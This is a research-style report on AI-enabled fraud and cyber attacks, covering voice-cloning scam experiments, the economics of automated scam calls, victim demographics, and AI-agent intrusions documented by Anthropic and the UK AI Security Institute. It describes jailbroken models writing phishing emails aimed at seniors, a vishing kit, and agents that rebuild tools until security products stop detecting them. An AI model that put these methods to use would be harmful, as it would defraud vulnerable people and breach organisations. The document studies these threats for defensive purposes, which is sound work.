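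The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps separate records. Altwlkany and colleagues cite its figure of $1.1 billion for fraud that began with a phone call in 2025. The Congressional Research Service cites more than $3.5 billion for impostor scams, in which text messages were the most common method of contact. None of these totals separates out threat B, the cloned voice of a relative. The FBI's count of AI-related fraud isn't limited to phone calls, and the FTC's total for phone fraud includes human callers. Adding the totals would count some victims twice.

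The nuisance of unwanted robocalls, estimated at $1.6 billion, is in the same range as the total for reported phone fraud. This comparison understates the harm from fraud, because the nuisance estimate covers every unwanted call while the fraud figure covers only victims who reported their losses.

The data also make $20,000 look high for a typical phone scam. The median reported loss to phone fraud in 2025 was $1,835, which is level 1 on the MIT scale. The average was about twice as large because a few victims lose a great deal. The average rose from $3,690 in the first half of 2025 (Murray and colleagues) to $3,973 in the first half of 2026 (WJR), even as unwanted calls declined. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of fraud, since a scammer who makes fewer calls but chooses victims better can do more damage.

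### From simulated scams to 4,100 listeners

Complaint data measure how much people lose but not how well AI callers perform, so researchers have run experiments. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested agents on simulated scams from beginning to end, and they succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the scam. That result is now mostly of historical interest. The models are two years old, and the success rate measured whether an agent could complete the steps of a simulated scam, not whether a real victim would believe the agent.

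*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested AI voice phishing ("vishing") calls on real people. The researchers did not tell participants that the caller was an AI or what information it was trying to get. They gave each participant invented information, some of it sensitive, and ran four rounds to see whether knowing more about the study made people more guarded. This made the test more like a real attack, but people may protect an invented account number less carefully than their own.

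Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, had participants hear a recording or read a transcript instead of holding a live conversation, which allowed a large sample. They recruited 4,100 people to represent adult internet users in the US and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. The voices came from six AI systems and from human speakers, and the scams used five stories: a problem with a MasterCard, a problem with a Gmail account, an appeal for donations, a call involving the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress. Participants rated the caller on five-point scales for qualities such as trustworthiness and persuasiveness, and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The researchers also interviewed 12 people at length.

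| Scam | Voice | Would or might comply |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the five stories | AI | 16.5% |
| Sister in distress | AI clone | 36.1% |
| Appeal for donations | Human | 32.6% |
| Police and grandmother | Human | 24.1% |

The caller's story strongly affected compliance. The odds of complying were 5.33 times as high for the sister in distress as for the MasterCard call. Odds are the number of people who comply divided by the number who don't, so the sister's 36.1% compliance rate means odds of 0.56. Dividing by 5.33 implies that roughly 10% complied with the MasterCard call, which makes the sister's rate nearly four times as high. Compliance with the Gmail call was about as low as with the MasterCard call, which suggests that naming a different company makes little difference if the listener has no emotional reason to help.

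Both headline percentages include people who answered "unsure". If half of the 36.1% were unsure, and a quarter of those would have paid in the end, the real rate would be about 23%. Participants were also judging a recording in a survey, with no money at stake and no relative in trouble. The cloned voice presumably didn't belong to the listener's own sister, so participants had to imagine the relationship the scam relies on.

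These differences from real calls could bias the result in both directions. The survey could understate how often real calls succeed, because people answering it have time to think and may expect a trick. A live caller can also answer doubts and apply pressure, and a voice the victim has known since childhood should be more convincing than a stranger's. But the survey could also overstate success, because saying "yes" on a questionnaire is much easier than going to the bank and transferring $5,000. The experiment is better evidence for the ranking of the stories than for predicting how many real calls would succeed.

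The 36.1% figure is also subject to sampling error. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each condition had about 111 people and the margin of error is around nine percentage points. The true figure for that condition could plausibly be between 27% and 45%.

Participants correctly identified AI voices 70% of the time but human voices only 24% to 46% of the time. They tended to suspect AI whichever kind of voice they heard, so the 70% figure doesn't show that people can reliably detect AI calls. Someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 100% on the AI voices and zero on the human ones. People who used AI often did no better than people who never used it. The FBI's count also needs to be treated with care, because victims who can't tell AI voices from human ones will mislabel calls in both directions.

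Persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured, whether or not the listener thought the caller was human. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation, not superhuman persuasion. Their comparison of voices supports this, because a human asking for donations did almost as well as the best AI clone. Advice to listen for a robotic voice is therefore unlikely to protect many people. Hanging up and ringing the person the caller claims to be works equally well against AI and human impostors.

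### When an AI caller pays for itself

The case for cheap automation rests on an estimate of profit. Heiding and colleagues calculate that a scam caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the six AI systems would also lose money, while the other three would make between $1 and $3 an hour. Building the system takes an estimated 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour, or $16,120, and the researchers work out how long it would have to call without stopping to recover that sum:

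| Voice system | Days to break even | Implied profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 226 | $2.97 |
| Gemini | 282 | $2.38 |
| Sesame | 655 | $1.03 |

The last column comes from dividing $16,120 by the number of hours in the period. It matches the reported range only if one phone line runs 24 hours a day, and neither half of that assumption is realistic. Few people will discuss their credit card at four in the morning, but nothing restricts an AI system to one call at a time. A more general formula is:

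days to break even = building cost ÷ (profit per hour × hours per day × number of lines)

Changing one or two inputs gives very different answers:

| Assumption | ElevenLabs (days) | Sesame (days) |
|---|---|---|
| As published: one line, 24 hours a day | 226 | 655 |
| One line, 8 hours a day | 678 | 1,965 |
| 100 lines, 8 hours a day | 7 | 20 |
| One line, 24 hours, running costs $1 an hour lower | 169 | 332 |
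| One line, 24 hours, engineer paid $10 an hour | 36 | 106 |
| One line, 24 hours, ready-made kit for $500 | 7 | 20 |

Cheaper models make the most difference where profits are small. Saving $1 an hour nearly doubles the profit with Sesame but raises it by only a third with ElevenLabs. The same saving could make some of the three loss-making systems profitable, depending on how large their losses are. Running many lines at once would increase profits much more, although blocked numbers and slow collection would reduce that gain.

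The $500 price is hypothetical, but kits of this type exist. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports findings by the security firm Group-IB on a criminal kit called Balonx. One of its modules calls victims and uses a language model posing as a bank employee to hold the whole conversation. Criminals who can buy such a kit don't need 260 hours of engineering, which removes the largest obstacle in the published calculation. The kit's existence is not evidence that it makes money.

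Lower wages outside the US weaken the comparison with human callers. If an American caller costs $30 an hour in total and loses $27, the calls bring in $3 an hour, so a caller who costs $2 an hour would make a profit of $1, about as much as the Sesame system. Many scam calls to Americans already come from overseas call centres, so the cheaper caller is the relevant competitor. *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the same team's research on email, may point the other way. Heiding has commented that AI models were more cost-efficient there than even scammers in lower-income countries. But writing emails and holding phone conversations have different costs, so the result may not carry over. The firmer advantage of an AI caller is that a gang can add a hundred lines in an afternoon without recruiting anybody.

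The profit estimates are also sensitive to error because they are small differences between larger sums. For example, a line that brings in $5 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run makes a profit of $3. If half of the expected victims don't pay, revenue falls to $2.50 and profit to 50 cents, and a line running 24 hours a day takes 1,343 days to break even instead of 224. An error of that size is quite possible, since the experiment counted unsure people as compliant.

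Scammers also need someone to collect the money. Murray and colleagues describe a New Jersey man who was sentenced in June 2025 to more than six years in prison for his part in a scam that took nearly $2 million from older people. Callers overseas posed as government agents, and the man drove to Florida and along the East Coast to pick up cash and gold. An AI system could have replaced the callers but not the driver. Banks and police can therefore limit losses by concentrating on how the money is collected, however cheap the calls become.

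### The dating-app network of April 2026

A phone scam usually ends within an hour, but a fraudster posing as a romantic partner may have to keep a conversation going for weeks, which is expensive if people have to be paid to do it. In the dating-app network of April 2026, 4,700 AI personas reached at least 25,000 people, or about five per persona. If all the conversations had run at once and each had taken a human operator ten minutes a day, the network would have needed about 520 full-time staff.

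To place the network on the scale, investigators would need to know how many people paid and how much, not just how many it reached. If 1% of the people reached lost $2,000 each, the total would be $500,000, which is level 2. If 10% lost $20,000 each, it would be $50 million, which is level 3. Victims of this type of fraud may be too embarrassed to tell investigators what they lost. People who paid nothing may still have confided things they would only tell a partner, which a criminal with those messages could use for blackmail.

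## Who loses most to scams: age, education and income

National totals such as the FBI's $893 million for AI-related fraud don't show who lost the money. In a Pew Research Center survey of 9,397 American adults, reported in *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025), 84% thought people aged 65 and over were extremely or very likely to fall for an online scam, while only 22% thought so of adults aged 30 and under. They saw a smaller difference by education, with 29% considering people without a college degree highly likely to become victims, compared with 18% for graduates.

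Some research supports the stereotype that scam victims are older and less educated. The review *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* describes people over 55 in the UK as less educated, more isolated and particularly vulnerable to scams, and puts their losses per incident at nearly double those of the youngest group. Other data generally confirm that older people lose more per incident. Whether older and less-educated people also become victims more often depends on what counts as a victim.

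### Contact, compliance, loss and size of loss

A scammer contacts someone, the person may do what the scammer asks, some of those who comply lose money, and a few lose a great deal. Basaran Sahin, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns in Fraud Awareness*, surveyed about 1,500 American adults on the first three stages. Fraudsters had targeted 72% of them at some point. Of those targeted, 54% had interacted with the fraudster, and 34% of those who interacted had lost money, which is 13% of the whole sample. Counting everyone a scammer has approached as a victim therefore gives a total more than five times as high as counting only people who lost money.

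The Pew survey gives rates by age and income at similar stages:

| Group | Gets scam calls at least weekly | Ever gave away personal information in a scam | Ever lost money to an online scam or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 61% | 26% | 26% |
| Ages 30–49 | 69% | 24% | 22% |
| Ages 50–64 | 71% | 21% | 20% |
| Ages 65 and over | 68% | 24% | 15% |
| Lower income | 67% | 29% | 26% |
| Middle income | 68% | 21% | 20% |
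| Upper income | 70% | 19% | 15% |

The oldest group hands over information about as often as the youngest but loses money much less often. The last column also includes fraudulent charges on a stolen card number, so some people lost money without complying with a scam.

### Older people lose less often, but more at a time

The Pew question covered a person's whole life. Someone aged 70 has had more years to lose money than someone aged 25, which makes the gap between 15% and 26% more striking, although people may forget old losses. Sampling error is at most four percentage points for either group, too small to explain an 11-point gap.

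Complaints to the FTC (2025) show the same pattern. Relative to their share of the population, adults aged 60 and over reported losing money less often than younger adults in 2024, and about 74% of their fraud reports involved no loss. Those who did lose money lost more than younger adults, with a median loss of $900. The median was $1,650 for people aged 80 and over, the highest of any age group.

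Average losses are much higher than median losses. Older adults filed 109,580 reports of a loss, totaling nearly $2.4 billion, or about $21,900 each, while their median loss was $900. Losses above $100,000 made up only 5% of those reports but 68% of the money. A bank that wants to reduce the total should therefore concentrate on the few thousand people who are about to transfer most of their savings, which is a different task from protecting the typical older victim.

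The FBI's figures for AI-related fraud are similarly lopsided. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the complaints, or 14%, according to PPC Land. They lost $352 million, or 39% of the total, according to *New FBI Report* from AARP, an American organisation for people over 50. That is about $112,000 per complaint, compared with $28,000 for everyone else, including people who gave no age. The category covers both cloned voices and deepfakes in investment schemes, and investment schemes probably account for most of the money, given averages this high.

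Other surveys seem to contradict the finding that older people lose money less often. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* reports that 41% of Americans aged 50 and over had been victims, compared with 35% of younger adults. But these figures also count people whose personal information a criminal had misused, so they do not measure only lost money. *Financial Fraud in the United States*, from the FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that regulates US brokerage firms, is harder to reconcile with Pew. It found that among people targeted by a fraudster, those aged 65 and over were 34% more likely to lose money than those in their forties. But that research dates from 2013, and scams have changed a good deal since.

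*Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* (Kemp and Erades Pérez, 2023) analysed a 2019 survey of 26,735 people in the EU, which then included the UK. Over two years, 47% of people aged 65 and over had experienced fraud, compared with 57% of those under 35. After adjustment for internet use, online shopping and other factors, the result reversed, and the younger group had 34% lower odds of experiencing fraud. An older person who shops online every month may therefore face more risk than a younger person with the same habits, but fewer older people have those habits. The unadjusted rate is the right one for counting today's victims, though the adjusted result may be a better guide to what happens when today's online shoppers grow old.

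The survey also counted an impostor's request for personal details as fraud, even if the recipient ignored it. About 19% of the oldest group's incidents led to a financial loss, compared with 27% of the youngest group's. Multiplying these shares by each group's rate of fraud suggests that roughly 9% of the oldest group and 16% of the youngest lost money, almost the same ratio as in the Pew survey.

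Age also affects which scams succeed. Older Americans were five times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to fake technical support, and 36% more likely to report a loss to someone posing as a government official. They were less likely to report losses to fake shops and fake jobs. For people aged 80 and over, the FTC received far more loss reports about scams that began with a phone call than about scams that began with any other contact method. AI agents that make scam calls would therefore use the channel that already works best against the age group with the highest median loss.

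### A phishing test on 108 seniors

Surveys and complaints depend on what people notice, remember and admit. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recorded behaviour directly. They recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, sent each of them one to three phishing emails written by AI models, and used a web server to log who opened the links. Twelve volunteers (11%) each clicked the link in one of the 268 emails. With a sample this small, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be from 6% to 18%.

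The test shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people, but no younger group received the same emails, so it can't show whether older people are easier to fool. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful, and members of a computer club may know more about phishing than most people their age. A click is also only an early step in falling for a scam, and the test, like the 4,100-person experiment with scam calls, did not measure how many people would have gone on to lose money.

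One of the people who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician, who fits the stereotype that scam victims are old but not the stereotype that they are poorly educated. He told the researchers that he had nearly lost money in a real scam shortly before, but his bank declined the transaction.

### Schooling and financial literacy

Recent American survey data support the common view that people with less education are more likely to lose money to scams. Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026), in *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, surveyed 1,004 adults in September 2025. Among people without a high school diploma, 22% said they had definitely or probably lost money to fraud in the past year, compared with 11% of college graduates. The 22% figure is probably based on few respondents. If one in ten lacked a diploma, its margin of error is at least eight percentage points.

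The European data lean the other way. *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* found that highly educated people had 17% higher odds of experiencing online fraud than people with low levels of education, after adjusting for age, internet use and financial situation. They also had 25% higher odds of "monetary fraud", which includes fake investments, fake tickets and lottery wins that require a fee. There was no clear difference for scams involving purchases. Kemp and Erades Pérez describe the results for education as inconsistent, and the effects are modest. An increase of 25% in the odds would raise the rate of monetary fraud from the overall 39% to about 44%.

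Among people who had experienced online fraud, the highly educated had 32% higher odds of losing money. Educated people may recognise more scam attempts, which would raise their rates in a survey that counts attempts, but this can't be the whole explanation. The extra incidents would mostly be harmless, so they should lower the share of educated people's incidents that end in a loss.

*Who fraudsters really target* (2026), Police Professional's summary of a research review, offers overconfidence as another explanation: educated people trust themselves to spot a scam and so pay less attention. Fontes and colleagues found evidence that partly supports this. They asked people whether they would accept an investment with a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year, which no honest seller could offer. Among people earning at least $100,000, 79% were confident that they could detect fraud, yet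 74% said they would definitely or probably invest. Among those earning under $50,000, 58% said they would, though some may have declined only because they had no money to invest. The high earners had nevertheless lost money about half as often in the past year, so overconfidence may make them easier targets for investment fraud but not for scams in general.

Schooling is also a poor measure of financial literacy. Basaran Sahin and colleagues tested financial literacy with three questions on interest, inflation and diversification, and asked people to list the types of fraud they could think of. People with better scores were more likely to mention threat-based fraud, in which scammers use fear to rush people into acting. This was the only kind of awareness associated with a lower chance of having lost money. But college graduates were less likely to mention it than people who had only finished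 high school (16% compared with 27%), after adjustment for financial literacy and other factors.

The survey can't show that awareness prevented the losses, but FINRA's *New Fraud Research* also links low financial literacy and social isolation to losing money. A bank trying to predict which customers need help would probably learn more from asking a few questions about money than from asking about their degrees.

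### Lower incomes, more frequent losses

In the Pew survey, 26% of people in lower-income households had lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 15% in upper-income households. Fontes and colleagues found a similar gap for the past year, 19% for people earning under $50,000 and 10% for those earning at least $100,000. Upper-income people were more likely to report weekly scam emails (72% against 58%), so the gap seems to arise after the scammer makes contact, not because lower-income people are contacted more.

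Two other sources found a similar pattern. DeLiema and Witt (2022), in *Risk Factors and Impact of Financial Fraud on Older Adults*, found that among people who complained to the FTC, those in disadvantaged areas were more likely to have lost money rather than only spotted an attempt. Houtti, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting*, compared 12 countries and found higher loss rates in the poorer ones. In South Africa, 25% of internet users had lost money in the past year, compared with 7% in South Korea. But a comparison between countries can't show that poorer people within each country lose money more often.

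Police Professional, by contrast, reports that higher earners are more likely to say they have been victims. The type of scam may explain part of the disagreement, since investment fraud needs victims with money to invest. Age may also explain some of the income gap in the Pew comparison, because many young adults have low incomes and young adults lose money more often.

### How reporting could create these patterns

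The FTC cites an estimate that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Those who complain are not typical victims. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, found higher complaint rates in more educated, richer and older communities. Those communities could have more fraud, or their victims could be more likely to complain, but Public Citizen's *New study confirms that few consumers complain to government agencies* describes survey evidence that more educated victims are more likely to complain.

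This difference could reverse the apparent effect of education. Suppose that 220 of every 1,000 people without a diploma and 110 of every 1,000 graduates lose money, as in the survey by Fontes and colleagues. If 4% of the victims without a diploma and 10% of the graduate victims complain, an agency receives about 9 complaints per 1,000 people without a diploma and 11 per 1,000 graduates. Graduates would appear to be victims more often, although they lose money half as often.

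Selective reporting could exaggerate the size of older people's losses. If older people keep quiet about small losses, the median reported loss rises. Relatives may have a similar effect, because they are more likely to step in when the loss is large. Someone else filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000.

It is harder to say whether selective reporting also explains why older people report losses less often. They file many reports about scams they spotted in time, so they are not reluctant to contact the FTC. But reporting a scam that failed is much less embarrassing than reporting one that worked.

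Complaint data could either overstate or understate how often poor people lose money to scams. Poorer communities complain less, but people complain more when a loss hurts their finances, and a loss of a given size hurts a poor household more. In the Pew survey, 42% of those whose finances suffered significantly had told the police, compared with 16% of those who suffered little or no financial harm.

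Survey respondents need not have filed a formal complaint, but they can still hide a loss or fail to recognise it. Houtti and colleagues cite studies in which only about half of known fraud victims admitted it when asked. Concealment alone could explain Pew's gap by age or by income only if the group with the 26% rate admitted all its losses and the group with the 15% rate admitted just 58% of them. That is possible, but nothing in these studies suggests so large a difference in candour. Complaints and surveys also both show older people losing money less often, which makes that finding more reliable than the findings on education.

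### Weighing a loss by what the victim has

Adding up dollars treats $1,800 as the same loss for everyone. Economists often assume instead that an extra dollar matters less to a person who already has many. One common version measures well-being, or *utility*, by the natural logarithm of wealth. Someone with savings of *W* who loses *L* then suffers a harm of:

harm = ln(*W*) − ln(*W* − *L*) = −ln(1 − *L*/*W*)

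Harm depends only on the fraction of savings lost. Losing $1,800 from savings of $9,000 is a 20% loss, and the harm is 0.223. Losing the same amount from savings of $180,000 is a 1% loss, and the harm is 0.01005. The first harm is about 22 times as large. The wealthier person would have to lose $36,000 to suffer the same harm.

Weighting losses relative to victims' savings can reverse a ranking. Suppose one scam takes $1,800 each from 1,000 people with $9,000 in savings, and another takes $36,000 each from 100 people with $180,000. The second takes twice as much money ($3.6 million against $1.8 million), but each victim of either scam loses 20% of their savings. The first scam has ten times as many victims, so it does ten times as much weighted harm.

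The main argument for weighting is that it reflects how much a loss affects someone's life. A household that loses a fifth of its savings may be unable to pay for a car repair, while one that loses a hundredth may barely notice. Among Americans who had lost money, 30% told Pew that it had hurt their finances a great deal or a fair amount, and about 42% said it had done little or no harm. Kemp and Erades Pérez found that European fraud victims in financial difficulty had about 2.4 times the odds of an effect on their physical health, compared with financially comfortable victims. This fits the argument for weighting, though the victims in difficulty may already have been in worse health.

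One objection is that the logarithm is only one choice among many. Economists use a more general formula with a parameter, η, that sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. The results depend heavily on it:

| η | How many times as much the loss from $9,000 counts |
|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts equally) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 22 |
| 2 | 495 |

The logarithmic formula also fails for people with little or no money, because it makes the loss of someone's last dollar infinitely bad and is undefined for people in debt.

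Savings may be the wrong measure of means, too. Suppose the person with $9,000 is 25 and will earn the equivalent of $1 million over a career, while the one with $180,000 is retired with a pension worth $200,000. The $1,800 loss is then 0.18% of the young worker's combined savings and future income and 0.47% of the retiree's, so the retiree's loss counts about 2.7 times as much. Savings matter more in the short run, because future wages can't cover this month's rent, but a retiree has little chance to earn the money back. The choice of measure determines whether weighting gives more importance to the losses of younger or older victims.

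A victim's wealth also doesn't account for all of the harm. In the European survey, 8.1% of fraud victims aged 65 and over reported a physical effect, compared with 4.9% of those under 35, even though fewer of the older victims had lost money. Some reasons for fighting fraud apply however wealthy the victim is. Stolen money funds further scams, and a police force that gave little weight to thefts from wealthy people would be hard to defend.

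An analyst who uses weights should convert the results back into dollars so that they still fit a scale of severity. One way is to find the loss that would be equally bad for a reference household with, say, $90,000 in savings. The $1,800 taken from savings of $9,000 becomes $18,000, which moves it from level 1 to level 2 on the MIT scale, while the same sum taken from $180,000 becomes $900 and stays at level 1. This is difficult in practice because it requires knowing victims' savings, and only about 45% of the fraud reports in the FTC's 2024 data included even the victim's age.

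## Cyber attacks carried out by agents

Data theft (threat C) and an attack that stops an essential service (threat D) usually both begin with an intruder getting into an organisation's computer network. They differ in what the intruder does next. An assessor can therefore study the break-in once for both threats, but has to estimate the harm from each separately.

### The stages of an intrusion

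Security analysts describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. In simplified form:

- *Reconnaissance*: the intruder finds out which systems the target has and where they may be weak.
- *Initial access*: the intruder gets in, often with a stolen password or through a flaw that the target hasn't fixed.
- *Spreading*: the intruder gains control of more powerful accounts and moves from one machine to others, which analysts call lateral movement.
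- *Collection and removal*: the intruder finds valuable data and copies it out.
- *Impact*: the intruder locks, damages or switches off systems.

An attacker has to avoid detection at every stage. An extortionist who only steals data can skip the last stage and demand payment, so C, unlike D, can happen without any impact on the victim's systems.

Agents now do some of the work at every stage of a cyber attack. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared a year of misuse of Anthropic's Claude models with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 broad tactics. They found attackers using AI for all 14. Different attackers wanted help with different parts, so this doesn't mean one agent can carry out a whole attack. Individual cases are better evidence of how much of an attack an agent can handle.

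### Recorded cases, August 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of attacks by agents:

| Case | Actor | AI's share | Victims | Result | What humans decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, reported August 2025 | One criminal | Most stages, including the ransom notes | At least 17 organisations | Stolen records and ransom demands | The goal, the preferred methods and when to move on |
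| Espionage, reported November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | 80–90% of tactical work | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Stolen data and lasting access | Targets, permission to break in, and which data to take |
| Espionage, reported September 2026 | An operation consistent with Russian state espionage | Work at every stage | More than 20 targets | Stolen mail, drone technology and identity records | Targets, and changes to the automated workflows |
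| Data theft, reported September 2026 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | "Nearly all of the work" in one breach | Software firms, an airline, an energy company and others | Stolen customer data and ransom demands | Broad goals and targets |

The extortion case of August 2025 closely matches threat C. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and the criminal reached all of them within about a month. According to Anthropic, the agent helped decide which data to copy, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote a separate ransom note for each. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. If all 17 organisations received one in that range, the total was between $1.3 million and $8.5 million, which is level 3 on the MIT scale. Actual losses could be lower, because victims may refuse to pay the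 ransom, or higher, because they have to pay for investigators, lawyers and repairs either way.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives examples of how little time the humans spent. In one, the agent worked for one to four hours to find and test a weakness, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the break-in. In another, the agent spent two to six hours going through a victim's database, and the person needed five to 20 minutes. At the top of both ranges, a person would spend half an hour on each target, so one operator could supervise 16 targets in an eight-hour day.

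The 80–90% figure is an estimate of the amount of work, based on the rate and pattern of requests. The remaining 10–20% included the most important decisions, such as whom to attack. The agents also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check their results. A year ago, Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but newer models have since done much better in tests.

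By September 2026, agents were also responding to defenders. In the Russian case, they monitored whether security products recognised the operation's tools, and rebuilt any that were detected until they went unnoticed again. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to detect a tool, because the attackers had to make another by hand. Anthropic argues that agents can now, "at least in theory", shift that burden back to the defenders. The operation stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

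The ShinyHunters cases show how quickly a theft can now happen. One intruder used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, agents took sign-in credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The largest thefts were more serious than the theft of 500,000 records assumed earlier for threat C. A technology provider lost millions of payment card records, which is level 4 for privacy if they belong to more than a million people.

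Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects on its own models, so these reports would never include a gang running an open model on its own computers. The cases also don't show what the strongest models can do for an attacker, because none of these operations used Anthropic's most capable ones.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees attacks from the victims' side, whichever model the attackers used. It has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers use freely available software that turns a model into an attacking agent, and run it with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC gives no count, but its account suggests that people using models other than Claude also carry out attacks like those in Anthropic's reports.

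### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what most attackers use AI for. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done, and matched the summaries to ATT&CK's list of techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

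| Use of the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 84% |
| Developing malware and other tools | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised system | 56% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used AI mainly to prepare. Far fewer used it to make decisions inside a victim's network, where conditions change and mistakes can give an intruder away. The impact stage, which D requires, accounted for 2.8% of the observations. This is some evidence that agents have so far added more to C than to D, although attackers who shut down services may use other companies' models.

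The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components: the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Because the components are added, someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score, whereas multiplying them would give zero. The score therefore measures how much attention an account deserves rather than how likely its attack is to succeed.

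The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second half. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. They also saw more low-skilled and moderately skilled attackers using AI in live operations.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, which means it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was no better, with a correlation of 0.27. Using AI for lateral movement was a stronger sign of risk. The 54 accounts that did so had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

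Guru and colleagues conclude that what sets the most dangerous attackers apart is *orchestration*, the way they connect a model to tools so that it can carry out successive stages without help. Their main example is the Chinese group from November 2025. It used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used at least as many, but it scored 100 because its agents linked those techniques into a complete attack.

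This is plausible, but the statistics support it less directly than they support the finding about skill. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the researchers couldn't count it across the 832 accounts, and the argument relies heavily on one case. The score also rises with the size of the model's contribution, so attackers who let an agent do the hands-on work will tend to score higher almost by definition. Still, an assessor writing a threat model for C should probably spend less effort on the gang's technical training and more on the software it has built or downloaded.

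### Tests on simulated networks

Misuse reports describe what attackers did with the models they had, while tests can measure what newer models are able to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on short, self-contained hacking tasks and on whole simulated networks, known as cyber ranges.

For the short tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of:

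yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ *d*)

That is 2.8 times a year for a doubling time of eight months, and 5.9 times for 4.7 months.

Even the faster estimate was soon too low. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer measure how good the model is. At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months, or almost five doublings, but models did it in less than one year. The exact pace is uncertain because it depends on few long tasks, and AISI had timed only a few experts on them.

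The ranges are harder, because an agent has to plan a long attack and recover from its mistakes:

| Range | What it simulates | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

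AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the latest results, from December. The designers had deliberately left a way into the earlier ranges but not into Zero Energy, so the two OpenAI models had to find unintended weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computation, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

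At $168 an attempt, a single extortion payment of $75,000 would cover the computing cost of 446 attempts. This is a rough guide, since real networks differ from the range and criminals have other costs, but it suggests that computing costs will rarely hold a gang back.

Attackers can also get further by using more computation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the source of the two earlier ranges, found that each tenfold increase in the computation models used produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, with no sign of levelling off.

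A perfect score on Zero Energy leaves much unknown about real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the main gaps. The range had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding. It had no cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most company networks, which gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search through. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though it did not give them any passwords. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' ability to spread through a network than of their ability to break in from outside.

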